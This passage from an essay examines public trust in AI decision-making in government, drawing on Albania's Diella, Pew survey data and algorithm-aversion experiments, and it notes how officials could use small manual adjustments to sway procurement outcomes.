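More recent research suggests that people distinguish sharply between jobs. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults what role AI should play in various tasks. About 60% said it should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, but about 70% said it should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits. Rama now describes Diella as a tool that checks documents while people decide. That is much closer to searching for fraud, which most respondents accepted, than to governing, which most rejected, although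 the title of minister suggests a governing role.

Experiments have had similar results. In a study published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 Germans to assess different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. The participants regarded decisions by an AI system alone as illegitimate. When the system made suggestions and elected politicians decided, participants thought the process and its results were as good as under the existing arrangements, but less democratic. In a 2025 study, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch told some of 1,850 Germans that AI would help to run a public discussion, and told others that humans would. Those told about AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion.

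### Trust in machines or distrust of politicians

Oscar Jonsson, one of the IE researchers, connected the 2021 results with a long decline in people's belief in democracy. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it, because people who would give a seat in parliament to an AI out of trust in machines gave the same answer as those who would do so out of contempt for politicians.

To tell whether support for a machine comes from trust in it or distrust of humans, researchers can keep the machine the same and change the humans. If support comes from trust in the machine, it should stay about the same. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser did something like this in a 2021 experiment on traffic enforcement in the United States. Black respondents were more favourable to automated cameras when the police force they would otherwise deal with had few Black officers. The psychologist Noah Castelo found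 a similar pattern with corruption, in that people who thought human decision-makers were corrupt were less reluctant to rely on an algorithm.

<br>

At least part of the support for machines depends on how bad people think the alternative is. Such support can still be rational, because someone choosing between an official and a program ought to compare them. A driver who expects the police to treat him unfairly has a good reason to prefer a camera, and Albanians who have had to pay bribes have a similar reason to be interested in Diella.

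But distrust of officials is a reason to prefer a machine only if those officials don't control it. A camera that photographs every car that runs a red light leaves little for a prejudiced officer to decide, but whoever writes the criteria for a procurement system still decides a great deal. Albanians who support Diella because they think the government is corrupt are relying on that government to build it honestly. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that in a system without integrity, AI may become a black box that concentrates power instead of exposing abuses. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but her point is relevant to anyone who supports the machine because they distrust the government.

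### When people see the machine make mistakes

Most people who answer these surveys have never lived under a machine that made important decisions and got some of them wrong. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied how seeing mistakes affects trust. In some of the experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do, based on information from their applications, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Before choosing to bet on the model or on a human forecaster, participants saw how the model had performed, how the human had performed, both, or neither.

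The model made fewer mistakes than the people did. Participants who had watched it were still less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Seeing a person make mistakes discouraged them much less from relying on that person. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol later found that after one piece of bad advice in a forecasting task, people reduced their use of a computer's advice more than their use of a human adviser's.

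People don't start out with this attitude. In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The participants, who had not seen the algorithm fail, generally gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Together, the studies suggest that support for a machine ruler could be high before it takes office and fall quickly after its first well-publicised mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than its predecessors.

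The laboratory participants' aversion to the machine was a mistake, because it cost them money. Judging a machine's errors more harshly than a person's can make more sense in government, where one visible mistake may be evidence of thousands of others, as it was with Robodebt. This does not excuse people who choose the worse forecaster after seeing the complete records of both the machine and the human, but citizens rarely see those records.

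Dietvorst and his colleagues also found a way to reduce the aversion. In a 2018 study, they asked people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test. Only about a third chose to use the model when they could not change its predictions. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentile points, about three-quarters chose to use it. People who could change a prediction by only two points were about as willing to use the model as those who could change it by ten.

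A government could use this finding well, by keeping people's changes too small to do much harm to an accurate system. It could also use it to win support for a system that people would otherwise reject. If a ministry let its officials alter each bidder's score by two points out of a hundred, both officials and voters might feel that people were still in charge. In the road tender with the first set of weights, two points would be enough to give firm B the contract.
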